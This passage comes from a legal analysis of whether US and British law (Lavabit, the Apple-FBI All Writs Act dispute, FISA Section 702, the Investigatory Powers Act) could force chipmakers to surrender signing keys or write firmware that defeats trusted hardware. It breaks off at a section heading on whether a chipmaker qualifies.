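The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, upheld the contempt ruling on 16 April 2014. Lavabit argued that the law on metadata devices required it only to help attach the device, not to surrender keys. It had not made this argument in the trial court, where Levison's whole objection to giving up the keys under the June order was one sentence about compromising his network. A party that raises a new argument on appeal must at least show that the trial court made a plain error, and Lavabit did not try to. The judges did not examine the July warrant because the June order alone supported the contempt ruling.

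As a result, the appeals court never decided whether either statute allows the government to demand private keys. It also left open whether the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, allows the government to take a key that exposes every user in order to monitor one. The U.S. government (2013) had argued in its appeal brief that all of this was lawful. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit*, published the same day as the ruling, found little in the ruling to suggest how the judges would have decided these questions.

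Lavabit is therefore weak legal authority for taking a company's keys, but the trial court did order the handover, and fines brought compliance within days. The Justice Department cited the case in 2016 when it hinted that it could demand Apple's signing key.

A chipmaker would have better arguments against handing over a key than Lavabit had. Lavabit ran the service the target was using, but a chipmaker may have no dealings with the person under investigation. Lavabit's keys could also decrypt the target's traffic directly, while a chipmaker's signing key would only let the government make forgeries, which a judge might see as more than collecting evidence. But the trial judge in Lavabit's case accepted the government's promise to use the key against only one target, and the government could make the same promise again.

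### A provisioning database held abroad

Suppose an American chipmaker keeps copies of the secrets in its chips in a database run by a wholly owned subsidiary in Ireland. A US grand jury investigating one of the chipmaker's customers subpoenas the American parent for the secrets in a particular chip.

The CLOUD Act is irrelevant to this database, because it contains no customer's communications and the chipmaker holds it as a manufacturer. But a subpoena is subject to the same test of control as an order under the Act. Hemmings and colleagues think a court would almost certainly find that a parent controls the data of a subsidiary it wholly owns, since the parent can direct what the subsidiary does with the data.

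The outcome is less certain if the parent owns only part of the subsidiary. Hemmings and colleagues suggest banking law as a rough guide, under which a stake of 25% can count as control and one below 5% presumably does not. The outcome is also less certain if the chipmaker is Irish and only its sales subsidiary is American. US courts look for evidence that a subsidiary controls its parent's documents, such as shared managers or routine access, and in 2007 one court ordered an American subsidiary to produce its German parent's documents on such evidence.

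The chipmaker could also argue that Irish or EU law forbids the transfer. The EU's data protection law restricts handing personal data to foreign courts, but a chip's secret key will not usually count as personal data. Even a law that clearly applied might not block the order. When the Bank of Nova Scotia cited foreign secrecy laws, the court found that the American interest in a drug investigation outweighed them and upheld the order. Microsoft had argued that emails were different from bank records because they belonged to its customers. A chipmaker could not easily make that argument about secrets it had created or collected for its own use.

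The chipmaker's strongest defence may be technical. If the Irish database is an ordinary encrypted file and the parent can order staff to decrypt it, the subpoena would probably succeed. If the secrets are in a hardware security module that cannot export them, the company has no readable copy to produce. The government would then need an order for compelled assistance, requiring the company either to build a way to extract the secrets or to use the module on the government's behalf.

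### Consequences for trusted hardware

Trusted hardware protects data well against the orders the CLOUD Act covers, because a cloud operator that cannot read its customer's data cannot disclose it in readable form. Moving the data to another country adds little protection if the operator still controls it.

The vendor's own secrets are more exposed, though how exposed depends on which ones it keeps. Intel says it has deleted the root seal keys, and if so, no order can recover them from Intel. But a subpoena might force Intel and AMD to hand over the other chip secrets they appear to retain.

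The tools described here also require a criminal investigation. A company can challenge them in court, although an order may forbid it to tell its customers. A state that wanted a foreign competitor's model weights for its own use would have trouble presenting its demand as a search for evidence of a crime. The argument's second premise, that the state has the means to direct the vendor's power, would then have to rest on intelligence law or covert action.

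## Orders to write and sign code: the Apple–FBI dispute

An order to write and sign firmware that defeats a chip's protection would endanger the chipmaker's customers more than any other kind of compelled assistance. In February 2016 a US court gave Apple a similar order about a locked iPhone.

### The All Writs Act

The court relied on the All Writs Act, which Congress passed in 1789 as part of the law that set up the federal courts. The Act lets federal courts issue writs, or formal court orders, that are "necessary or appropriate" for carrying out the courts' own work, provided that the orders are also "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". A judge who has issued a valid warrant can use the Act to make other people help carry it out, even if no statute mentions that kind of help.

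The leading case on such help is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). In 1976 the FBI suspected that people at an address in New York were running an illegal gambling business by telephone. A judge allowed agents to monitor two lines with pen registers, which record the numbers dialled but not the conversation, and ordered the phone company to help. The company identified the right wires but refused to lease the FBI the spare lines needed to hide the devices. It suggested that the agents run their own cables from the suspects' apartment. The agents searched the neighbourhood for four days and found no way to do this without alerting the suspects.

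The Supreme Court upheld the order, with four of the nine justices dissenting on this point. Judges have since drawn three factors from its reasoning. The first is how close the company is to the matter under investigation. The suspects were using the phone company's lines, and the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. The second is the burden on the company, which must not be unreasonable. The company already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud, the work took little effort, and the FBI would pay the usual rates. The third is necessity. The Court saw "no conceivable way" to carry out the surveillance without the company's help.

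The justices also pointed out that in 1970 Congress had told courts to make phone companies help with wiretaps, which invade privacy more than pen registers do. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2016), filed in support of Apple, treats consistency with Congress's wishes as a fourth factor, and much of the Apple dispute concerned this factor.

### The San Bernardino order

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and both died soon afterwards. The FBI found an iPhone 5c that Farook had used for his county job. Agents had a warrant to search it, and the county, which owned the phone, consented to the search. But the phone had a passcode, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse its security features would erase the data after ten wrong tries.

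A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities. emptywheel's *DOJ's Clear Threat to Go After Apple's Source Code* (2016) gives the FBI's estimate that it could find Farook's in 26 minutes, which assumes that nothing on the phone interrupts the guessing. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to remove the obstacles on 16 February 2016, the day prosecutors asked. Under the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), Apple's help had to achieve three things:

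1. Bypass or disable the auto-erase function, whether or not Farook had turned it on.
2. Let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or any other available connection.
3. Ensure that the phone's software added no deliberate delay between attempts, beyond any that the hardware caused.

The order suggested that Apple supply a signed software file that would run from the phone's temporary memory and leave its operating system and stored data unchanged. Apple would build in the phone's unique identifier so that the file would load only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone at its own premises and let the FBI send guesses remotely. It could also use another method if the government agreed. Apple had to tell the government its reasonable costs and had five business days to object that the burden was unreasonable.

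The FBI could not do this alone because an iPhone runs only software that carries Apple's signature. The signature also enforced the limit to one phone. Prosecutors explained in the Justice Department's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that changing the identifier in the file would invalidate the signature, and that signing the file would not reveal Apple's key. This protected other iPhones from anyone who stole the file, but not from further court orders, since Apple could sign a similar file for any other phone.

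### Apple's objections and the government's replies

On 25 February, Apple asked the court to cancel the order. In its motion, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), Apple said that the case was not about "one isolated iPhone" and that the FBI wanted a "dangerous power".

#### Authority from Congress

Apple argued that Congress had considered giving the government this power and had not done so. It relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires phone companies to design their networks so that investigators with a court order can intercept calls. CALEA does not authorise law enforcement agencies to require "any specific design" from communications providers or manufacturers of telecommunications equipment. It exempts information services, such as online storage and messaging, and excuses phone companies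 from decrypting customers' communications unless they provided the encryption and have the information needed to undo it. Officials had discussed extending CALEA for years, but in October 2015 the FBI's director said that the administration was not seeking legislation at that time.

The Justice Department replied that courts have the power under the All Writs Act unless Congress takes it away. It argued that Congress's failure to pass a law proves little, because legislators may have thought existing law was enough. It also argued that CALEA's clause on design restricts only what agencies may demand under CALEA, while Apple faced a judge's order under a different law. It added that "manufacturer" in CALEA means a maker of switching and transmission equipment for phone networks, not a maker of phones.

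The government's reading is closer to the text of the clause, which restricts only the powers that CALEA grants. That reading would also leave most chipmakers unprotected, because a processor for cloud servers is not phone network equipment.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had decided a related case in 2003. The FBI wanted to listen to people in a car through the microphone of its built-in emergency call system. The judges held that wiretap law allowed a court to demand help from the company that ran the system, but only if this interfered minimally with its service. The majority ruled against the government because the customer could not use the emergency service properly while the FBI was listening. In the Apple case, prosecutors cited this ruling for a different point, that a statute displaces the All Writs Act only if it is detailed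 enough to leave no gap.

#### Closeness to the case

Apple said it had merely sold a product. The government's best answer was that Apple's phones run only software Apple has signed. The Justice Department argued that this control kept Apple much closer to its phones after sale than an ordinary manufacturer would be. The ACLU proposed a stricter test, under which the All Writs Act reaches only companies that possess or control the information the government wants. Apple fell outside that test because it had neither Farook's phone nor the data on it, whereas the phone company in United States v. New York Telephone Co. had controlled the lines that carried the dialled numbers.

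#### Burden

Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, or 12 to 40 person-weeks. The government offered to pay reasonable costs and noted that Apple had more than 100,000 employees. On labour alone, the government had the stronger case.

Apple was more worried about what would follow: many more orders, a loss of customers' trust, and similar demands from foreign governments. Prosecutors replied that the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld the 1976 order even though the phone company was plainly going to receive more. They also argued that foreign pressure came from Apple's choice to do business abroad, and that Apple was already giving data to China. Britain later made its own demand of Apple under British law.

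#### Compelled speech

Apple argued that computer code is speech, and that the First Amendment therefore bars the government from forcing a company to write code that contradicts its beliefs. The Justice Department answered that the order concerned what the software did, not any message. It said Apple could write whatever it liked in the programmers' comments, and that nobody outside the company would see the code. Prosecutors compared the order to a law requiring law schools to host military recruiters, which the Supreme Court had upheld in 2006 as a rule about conduct.

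The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, focused on the signature, arguing that it expresses Apple's approval of the code and that an order to sign would therefore make the company endorse something it opposed. This argument was not very persuasive for Farook's phone, since only the phone would check the signature and the public knew that Apple objected.

The argument would be much stronger if a court ordered a chipmaker to certify a false device key. A chip certificate is a factual statement to customers, so the government could not say it had no audience, and the order would force the chipmaker to tell those customers something false.

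#### Precedent

Apple said that no court had ever used the All Writs Act to make a private company build software for the government. Prosecutors cited a 1980 Ninth Circuit decision upholding an order that required a phone company to program twelve computers to trace calls. Another appeals court had approved a similar order in 1979.

These cases show that programming is not automatically an unreasonable burden. But both companies were setting up their own equipment to trace calls on their own networks, and neither had to disable a security feature in a product it had already sold.

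### Footnote 9

Pym's order let Apple keep its signing key and its source code, the human-readable form of its software. In footnote 9 of its brief of 10 March, the Justice Department said the FBI could not alter the phone's software itself without the source code and Apple's "private electronic signature", evidently the signing key. The department said the government had not demanded these because it expected Apple to find that "less palatable". It added that handing them over, if Apple preferred, might require less work from Apple's programmers, and cited the Lavabit ruling in support.

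In its reply, quoted by emptywheel, Apple treated the footnote as an implicit threat with "catastrophic security implications". The government's brief was inconsistent about the idea. Elsewhere in it, the government called the source code and signing key "the keys to the kingdom" and stressed that it had not requested them. It also argued that the FBI might not be able to use them, because Apple had implied that the government would not understand Apple's software well enough. emptywheel points out that Apple's engineer had said this about newly hired programmers, not about the FBI.

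The order described in the footnote would have required disclosure instead of assistance. The FBI could then have signed software for any iPhone, and only its own restraint would have kept it to one phone. Copying a key and some files takes far less labour than writing a new tool, so a court that measured burden only in working hours would prefer the more dangerous order.

### The contrary ruling in New York

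Magistrate Judge James Orenstein (2016) rejected the government's view of the Act in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* on 29 February, 13 days after Pym's order. Drug investigators wanted Apple to bypass the passcode on an iPhone belonging to Jun Feng, who had by then pleaded guilty to conspiring to sell methamphetamine. This was easier than the California request because Feng's phone ran an older operating system, which Apple could get past without creating new software. Apple had given this kind of help at least 70 times before.

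Orenstein nevertheless refused. He accepted that the order would help carry out a valid warrant, but not that it was "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". If that phrase covered everything Congress had not forbidden, he reasoned, the words "usages" and "principles" would add nothing. On the government's reading, he argued, courts could issue such orders even if every member of Congress had voted against a bill to authorise them, because Congress would have rejected the power without banning it. He concluded that a court cannot use the Act to grant a power that Congress has considered and declined to give.

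He also thought CALEA, together with other surveillance laws, probably implied a ban. These laws specify in detail which companies must help investigators, and none required this help from Apple. He called this part of the question close.

Orenstein would have refused even if the Act had applied. Feng had used his own phone, and Apple had done nothing to obstruct the investigation beyond declining to help. The government argued that Apple was close to the case because it still owned the phone's software and only licensed it to users. Orenstein warned that this argument would eventually apply to the maker of almost any product containing software. He counted both Apple's costs and its wish to protect its customers as part of the burden on the company. He asked the government whether a court could force a drug company to supply drugs for executions against its conscience. Prosecutors answered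 that it would depend on the facts. He found that answer unsatisfactory because it set no limit.

Orenstein's ruling covers the wording of the All Writs Act more thoroughly than the government's brief. The government relies on the Supreme Court's remark that courts may use such writs unless Congress confines them. But as Orenstein noted, the Court was discussing what is "necessary or appropriate", which is a separate requirement. His ruling is weaker on how to decide what Congress has rejected. Legislators discuss many ideas that never reach a vote, and he conceded that inaction alone proves little.

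### How the cases ended

Pym never ruled on Apple's objections. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government told her that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. GBH's *How a Gambling Case Does and Doesn't Apply to the iPhone Debate* (2016) noted that the legal question would remain unanswered if the method worked. A week later the government reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple. Pym then cancelled her order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016).

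Only 18 days before that report, prosecutors had written that undisputed evidence showed the FBI could not unlock the phone without Apple. They may have believed this, but a company's help is necessary only until somebody finds a flaw in its product, and a court cannot reliably predict when that will happen.

The government appealed against Orenstein's ruling on 7 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. The government dropped the case in April, after someone gave investigators the passcode. Neither dispute reached an appeals court. A chipmaker facing a similar order could cite Orenstein's reasoning, but a magistrate judge's decision does not bind other judges.

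### One tenant's memory in a data centre

Suppose investigators have a warrant for the data of a company that rents a protected virtual machine in an American data centre. The cloud provider can give them only encrypted memory. So a judge uses the All Writs Act to order the maker of the server's central processor to write and sign microcode that exposes the virtual machine's memory, and orders the provider to install it.

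The chipmaker's signature would be as necessary as Apple's. The judge could also limit the order to one machine by requiring microcode that does nothing on any other chip. As with Apple's file, an outsider who removed the limit would invalidate the signature.

The chipmaker is further from the case than Apple was. It probably sold the processor to a server manufacturer, which sold the server to the provider, which rented part of it to the tenant. The provider more closely resembles the phone company of 1976, because it owns the equipment the tenant is using. Under Orenstein's approach or the ACLU's test, the chipmaker would be too remote. A judge who thought control over signed software was enough would treat the chipmaker like Apple.

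The burden would also be greater in some respects. The FBI could work on Farook's phone in a laboratory, but the server is in use, and faulty microcode could crash it for every customer who shares it. In the 1980 case, the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to a similar fear because the phone company had not shown that malfunctions were much more likely. A chipmaker would therefore need evidence from its engineers. It could also argue that the order would defeat the purpose of a protected virtual machine.

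The government would find it hard to prove necessity, because with the provider's cooperation investigators could attach a memory-recording device like the one Chuang and colleagues built, or perhaps use a known flaw in the chip. The government might reply that these methods are slow and uncertain, and that the Act covers "appropriate" orders as well as necessary ones. It could reject the simplest alternative, asking the tenant, by pointing out that the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the FBI's need to keep the gamblers unaware.

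The analogy with Apple fails most clearly over the effect of a restart. Farook's data was in permanent storage, so the FBI could have restarted the phone with Apple's file without losing the data. The key to a protected virtual machine's memory lasts only while that machine is running, so a restart would destroy it. The microcode would therefore have to work on a live server, or investigators would have to wait for the tenant to start a new session.

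Reading live memory may also capture messages as they arrive, which would bring in wiretap law and its stricter conditions. The judge would then apply a detailed statute instead of filling a gap in the law. The chipmaker could cite the 2003 ruling on the car microphone if the microcode disrupted the tenant's service, but the ruling would be less useful if the tenant noticed nothing.

The greatest difference is that Apple did not have to deceive anyone, because Farook was dead and the phone's owner had agreed to the search. But the tenant is still using the server and may ask for a new attestation report at any time. To keep the search secret, the chipmaker might have to ensure that the report still described the machine as protected. Such an order would compel a false statement to a customer, giving the chipmaker a much stronger free speech objection than Apple had.

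A chipmaker that made these arguments would have a good chance of persuading a judge to cancel the order. But if it won mainly because writing safe microcode was too much work, the government could try the approach in footnote 9 and ask for the signing key instead.

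## Secret surveillance directives under FISA

Apple contested its order in public, and the statute behind the order was so general that one judge rejected the government's reading of it. A chipmaker dealing with an intelligence agency would probably have neither advantage. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States and expressly requires some companies to give technical help. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) reviews the government's applications in secret, usually hearing only from the government.

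FISA has given the government two ways to compel a company's help. Under Title I, the original part of the Act, a judge approves surveillance of one target and can order others to assist. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let officials choose targets themselves under rules that a court approved once a year, and send demands, called directives, straight to companies. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but existing directives remain in force and Congress may revive it.

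### Title I orders

To get a Title I order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is using or about to use the place or equipment to be monitored. FISA's definition of a foreign power includes terrorist groups and organisations that a foreign government directs and controls. A state-run AI laboratory would qualify, but an independent foreign company that trains AI models probably would not.

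Under the U.S. Code, the judge can direct a carrier, landlord, custodian "or other specified person" to supply "all information, facilities, or technical assistance necessary" for the surveillance while protecting its secrecy. Read on its own, the phrase "other specified person" could mean anybody, including a chipmaker.

The wiretap law for criminal cases contains nearly the same list, and the Ninth Circuit read it more narrowly in the 2003 case about the car microphone. It held that an "other person" must provide some service to the target and must be uniquely able to help, through its facilities or technical skill. A chipmaker whose signature the chip requires is uniquely able to help. It is less clear whether the chipmaker provides a service to the target. A firm that only sold the processor does not, but AMD, for example, also sends customers the certificates they need to check its chips.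 The 2003 ruling doesn't bind the FISC, though a chipmaker would certainly cite it.

The government could argue that the secrecy requirement obliges the chipmaker to issue a false attestation report, as part of the help needed to keep the surveillance secret. Under the All Writs Act, prosecutors would have to persuade a judge to infer such a duty. Title I contains wording the government could cite, although no published ruling has applied it to a company's false statement to its own customer.

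### How Section 702 worked

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent the FISC a certification describing their procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' data and searching what they collected. If the court approved it, officials could target any non-American they reasonably believed to be abroad, without a separate order for each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The government estimates it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net.

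These targets did not have to be agents of a foreign power. The collection only had to seek foreign intelligence information, which includes information about a foreign country that relates to US defence, security or foreign affairs. A foreign AI company that rents servers from an American cloud provider is therefore a much easier target under Section 702 than under Title I. The government might argue that the company's model weights are themselves foreign intelligence. The government could not target an American AI company this way, because FISA treats most American companies as US persons.

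A directive could require a company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". The company also had to keep the collection secret and disrupt the target's service as little as possible. The government paid for the help, and the company was immune from lawsuits over it.

A company could ask the FISC to cancel or change a directive. If it refused to comply, the government could ask the court to enforce the directive. The court has 30 days to resolve the dispute, and a company that does not comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026).

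In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with directives issued under the Protect America Act, a temporary predecessor of Section 702. After the FISC ruled against Yahoo in 2008, the government sought a fine of at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo complied while it appealed, and lost the appeal.

The main difference from the Apple case is when a judge sees the demand. Magistrate Judge Pym approved a description of the software before Apple had to write anything, and Apple could then object. Under Section 702, the FISC approved general procedures, and it examined what officials demanded of a particular company only if the company or the government brought a dispute to court.

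### Who counts as a provider

Officials could send directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". The U.S. Code's definition of this term had five parts until Congress added a sixth in 2024. The table applies them to three hypothetical chipmakers, each of which does everything the previous one does.

| Part of the definition | Only sells chips | Also runs an attestation service | Also rents out cloud computers |
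|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications carriers | No | No | Usually not |
| Services that let users send or receive communications | Only as the host of its staff's email | Doubtful | Often |
| Services that offer the public computer storage or processing | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Other communication service providers with access to communications | No | Doubtful | Yes, if it offers communication services |
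| Since 2024, other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or may do so | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Officers, employees, custodians and agents of any of these | Only if it acts for a covered company | Yes, if the chipmaker is covered | Yes |

Peter Swire, who co-wrote the study of "control" discussed earlier, analysed the older parts for the law firm Alston & Bird. He considers the clause on carriers and the clause on storage and processing relatively narrow. The key clause, in his view, is the one on sending and receiving communications. If courts read this clause broadly, it covers any employer that gives its staff email accounts.

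Congress added the clause on equipment after the government lost a case over whether a company, whose name is still secret, was a provider. The FISC ruled in 2022 that it was not, and the appeals court for FISA cases agreed in 2023. The New York Times later reported that the company ran a data centre for cloud computing. The new clause excludes hotels and similar accommodation, homes, community facilities and restaurants. These exclusions suggest that the clause would otherwise cover many businesses, since almost any place with a Wi-Fi router has equipment that may carry communications.

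The Justice Department promised senators in April 2024 that it would use the clause only for the type of company in that case. The statute does not contain this limit, so a later administration could drop it. Congress wrote "any other service provider" in the clause, leaving out the word "communication". The Congressional Research Service includes that word when it describes the clause in one passage, and this narrower wording would exclude most chipmakers.

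### Three chipmakers

**A firm that only sells chips** has the strongest case for being outside Section 702. It hosts email for its staff, but courts applying the same definition in the Stored Communications Act generally ask what role a company played in handling the communications at issue. Hosting staff email should therefore not make the firm a provider for a stranger's rented server.

The 2024 clause is harder to dismiss. A firm that keeps issuing firmware for chips it has already sold arguably provides a service. The firm has no access to the servers in the ordinary sense, because the cloud provider controls them and decides what to install. The government could reply that the power to sign whatever the chip will run is a kind of access, much as it argued that Apple's signature kept Apple connected to its phones. The firm should probably win, but it would have to argue in secret, before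 a court whose opinions may reach the public months later with redactions.

A firm that also runs an attestation service would have trouble arguing that the 2024 clause does not apply to it. Customers send the firm's servers a report or a chip identifier, and the servers return a certificate or a verdict. This makes the firm a service provider, and it has access to the servers, which carry and store messages.

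Officials could then seek logs showing which machines a target had checked. They might also ask the service to approve a false machine, or the firm to sign altered firmware. The firm could answer that it is a provider only for its attestation servers and that the acquisition would happen elsewhere. But a directive could require "all" necessary assistance, and those words don't limit the help to the equipment that made the company a provider. If the government's reading prevailed, running a small web service would subject all of the firm's firmware signing and chip certification to these directives.

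Section 702 covered cloud companies even before 2024. Amazon and Google both rent out servers and design some of the chips in them. When the protection depends on a company's own chip, that company can write the firmware, sign it and install it on the target's machine, so one directive could cover all three steps. This removes the safeguard that Trask and colleagues saw in the need for two companies to collude.

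An ordinary cloud provider that uses AMD or Intel chips cannot read the tenant's protected data, so officials who wanted it would still need the chipmaker's help, a physical attack or a flaw in the chip.

### Directives that demand engineering

The best-known example of engineering work under FISA is an email scanner at Yahoo. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for a particular string of characters on behalf of US intelligence. Executives gave the job to the email engineers without telling the security team, which found the program within weeks and thought hackers had planted it. According to Reuters' sources, the head of security, Alex Stamos, resigned and told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages.

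The New York Times reported that a FISC judge had issued an individual order, which suggests that it was issued under Title I rather than Section 702. The newspaper also said that the scanner looked for a digital signature linked to a state-sponsored terrorist group, and that the engineers had adapted an existing filter for spam and child abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", but this present-tense statement did not rule out a scanner that Yahoo had already removed.

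If the reports are accurate, officials used FISA to make Yahoo write code that examined every customer's mail to find a few messages. That goes further than the order against Apple, which concerned one phone. But Yahoo was changing its own service on its own computers, as the phone companies did in the call-tracing cases, and it did not have to certify anything false. Ordering a chipmaker to alter and sign firmware for other companies' servers would be a larger step.

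The scanner also shows how hard it is to hide such work inside a company. Yahoo kept the project to a small group, but its security staff still discovered it quickly. A chipmaker's engineers also review code and examine strange behaviour, so a secret firmware project would need to be much better disguised or involve the people most likely to notice it. But the public did not learn about Yahoo's scanner for more than a year, which is plenty of time to steal a set of model weights.

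In 2017 Senator Ron Wyden asked intelligence officials in writing whether they could use Section 702 to make companies weaken encryption. According to ZDNet, which reported the answers that December, officials said they did not need the FISC's approval before asking a company to alter its encryption. If the company refused, the government could ask the court to compel it. Officials said they had not needed to ask the court "to date", but did not say whether they had ever asked a company to alter its encryption.

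These answers describe the procedure but don't settle the limits of the power, including whether "assistance" covers weakening a product. No published FISC ruling decides that question. If a company agreed quietly, there would be no ruling, so the absence of court cases is weak evidence of how often officials ask.

Wyden's USA RIGHTS Act, a 2017 bill, would have required officials to show the court that the help was necessary, narrowly tailored and not an undue burden on the company or on customers who were not targets. The company would not have had to comply until a court order described and approved the method. Congress did not pass the bill, but reform bills introduced in 2026 would also require court approval of the method of assistance. Such approval would help chipmakers more than most companies because altered firmware or a leaked key can endanger millions of customers who are not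 targets, and the court would have to consider them before any work began.

### The lapse of June 2026

Congress had set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026, then extended it to 12 June. On 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up a renewal, as Democrats demanded that President Trump reverse his choice of acting director of national intelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Fails to Advance Spy Powers Tool Before Leaving DC* (2026). The House left for recess six days later without passing a short extension, Roll Call reported in *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

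The lapse had little immediate effect. The FISC had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and the 2008 law keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until it expires. The companies keep their immunity, and the court can still hold them in contempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In 2008, the FISC ruled similarly in Yahoo's case that it could enforce directives after the Protect America Act had expired. The present authority runs through 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

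It is less clear whether officials can now send a directive to a company that had none before the lapse. The government could argue that the March authorisation, which is still in force, includes the power to issue new directives. A chipmaker could argue that the law preserves only directives that existed on 12 June. No published decision covers this point, and the chipmaker's argument would soon be useless if Congress renewed the section.

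In November the attorney general and the heads of US intelligence asked Congress to restore Section 702. Supporters wanted to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual bill that Congress almost always passes. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act before the new Congress met in January because he expected "a very different 702" afterwards. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, and more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to keep it out of the defence bill. Negotiators had not reached agreement by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still treated the outcome as open on 4 December.

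Most of this argument is about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. A warrant rule would protect Americans whose messages the agencies already have, but it would not limit what officials can demand from a company or protect a foreign customer whose data the agencies had obtained by breaking a chip's protection.

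### Renewal, reform or expiry

H.R. 8035, a House bill, would extend Section 702 without changes and so keep the 2024 clause. A chipmaker could not know how the government interpreted that clause until it received a directive. Foreign customers would have the most reason to worry, particularly if the chipmaker also ran an attestation service or a cloud business.

S. 3893, a Senate bill, would require a warrant for searches and narrow the definition of a provider. Under the definition used before 2024, a firm that only sells chips would almost certainly fall outside Section 702. The government could still argue that a firm with an attestation service processes data for the public, and cloud companies would remain covered. For those companies, requiring court approval of the surveillance method would be more useful than narrowing the definition, because a judge would have to approve any method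 that used the signing key.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a Title I order for each target after March 2027. Independent foreign companies would benefit most, and state-controlled laboratories much less, because officials would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Another FISA power lets the president authorise some surveillance for up to a year without a court order. It covers only communications channels that foreign powers use exclusively and property that they openly and exclusively control, so it would rarely apply to a server in an American company's data centre.

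Chipmakers would gain less from the lapse than their customers would. Title I orders apply to far fewer targets than Section 702 directives, but they can require help from any "other specified person", not just a communications provider. A firm that only sells chips might therefore have a weaker objection to a Title I order than to a directive.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June to have the intelligence agencies identify other ways of collecting intelligence on the targets they might lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. An executive order can direct what agencies collect, but it cannot by itself give them new legal power to compel a chipmaker. Agencies relying on one would have to either persuade the company to cooperate or act without its knowledge.

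## Capability notices in Britain and Australia

A capability notice is a secret order to build or keep the technical means of giving the state access later. It could require a company to be ready to open any customer's account on demand, whereas in 2016 a judge ordered Apple to make a software file for one dead man's phone. Investigators would still need a warrant for each person's data, but the company has to design its product so that it can comply with future warrants, and that design affects every customer.

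### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Secretary of State, in practice the home secretary, give a "technical capability notice" to a telecommunications operator. Under *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act, the minister must first consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. The minister can then give the notice only if a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, approves the decision. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that the notice is necessary and proportionate, but applies the principles of judicial review, which generally leave the choice itself to the minister.

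The company then has 28 days to ask for a review, as the Home Office explains in its consultation paper *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024). A second commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate, and a technical board considers the engineering and the expense. The minister decides whether to change, cancel or confirm the notice, and the head commissioner must approve any decision except cancellation. The government has to pay part of the company's costs. The company may not reveal the notice without permission.

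*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* (2018) list what a notice can require. An operator may have to start intercepting a person's communications within one working day of receiving a warrant, and be able to do so for one in 10,000 of its British users at once. For Apple's iCloud storage service, that would be about 4,000 people, based on an estimate of 39 to 40 million British users cited by the civil liberties group Liberty (2026). A notice can also require the operator to develop the means for "equipment interference", the Act's term for hacking. In either case, the operator may have to remove encryption applied by it or on its behalf, where reasonably practicable.

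The minister can give a notice to a company abroad and require it to act abroad. A British court can order the company to obey if the notice supports interception or the collection of communications data, such as who contacted whom, but the Act provides no such remedy if the notice supports only equipment interference. Firmware that exposes a server's memory looks more like equipment interference, though the government could call it interception if the firmware captured messages stored on the server.

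Parliament amended the Act in 2024. A company that asks for a review of a notice still does not have to comply with the disputed part, but during the review it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to help investigators. The minister can also require a company that has previously assisted investigators to give warning of specified changes to its services, though the Home Office says this does not cover security patches. A chipmaker subject to these rules might have to tell the minister before it stopped keeping copies of its chips' secrets, and might not be allowed to stop while it was contesting a notice. Notices now expire after two years unless the minister renews them with a commissioner's approval.

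### Would a chipmaker qualify?

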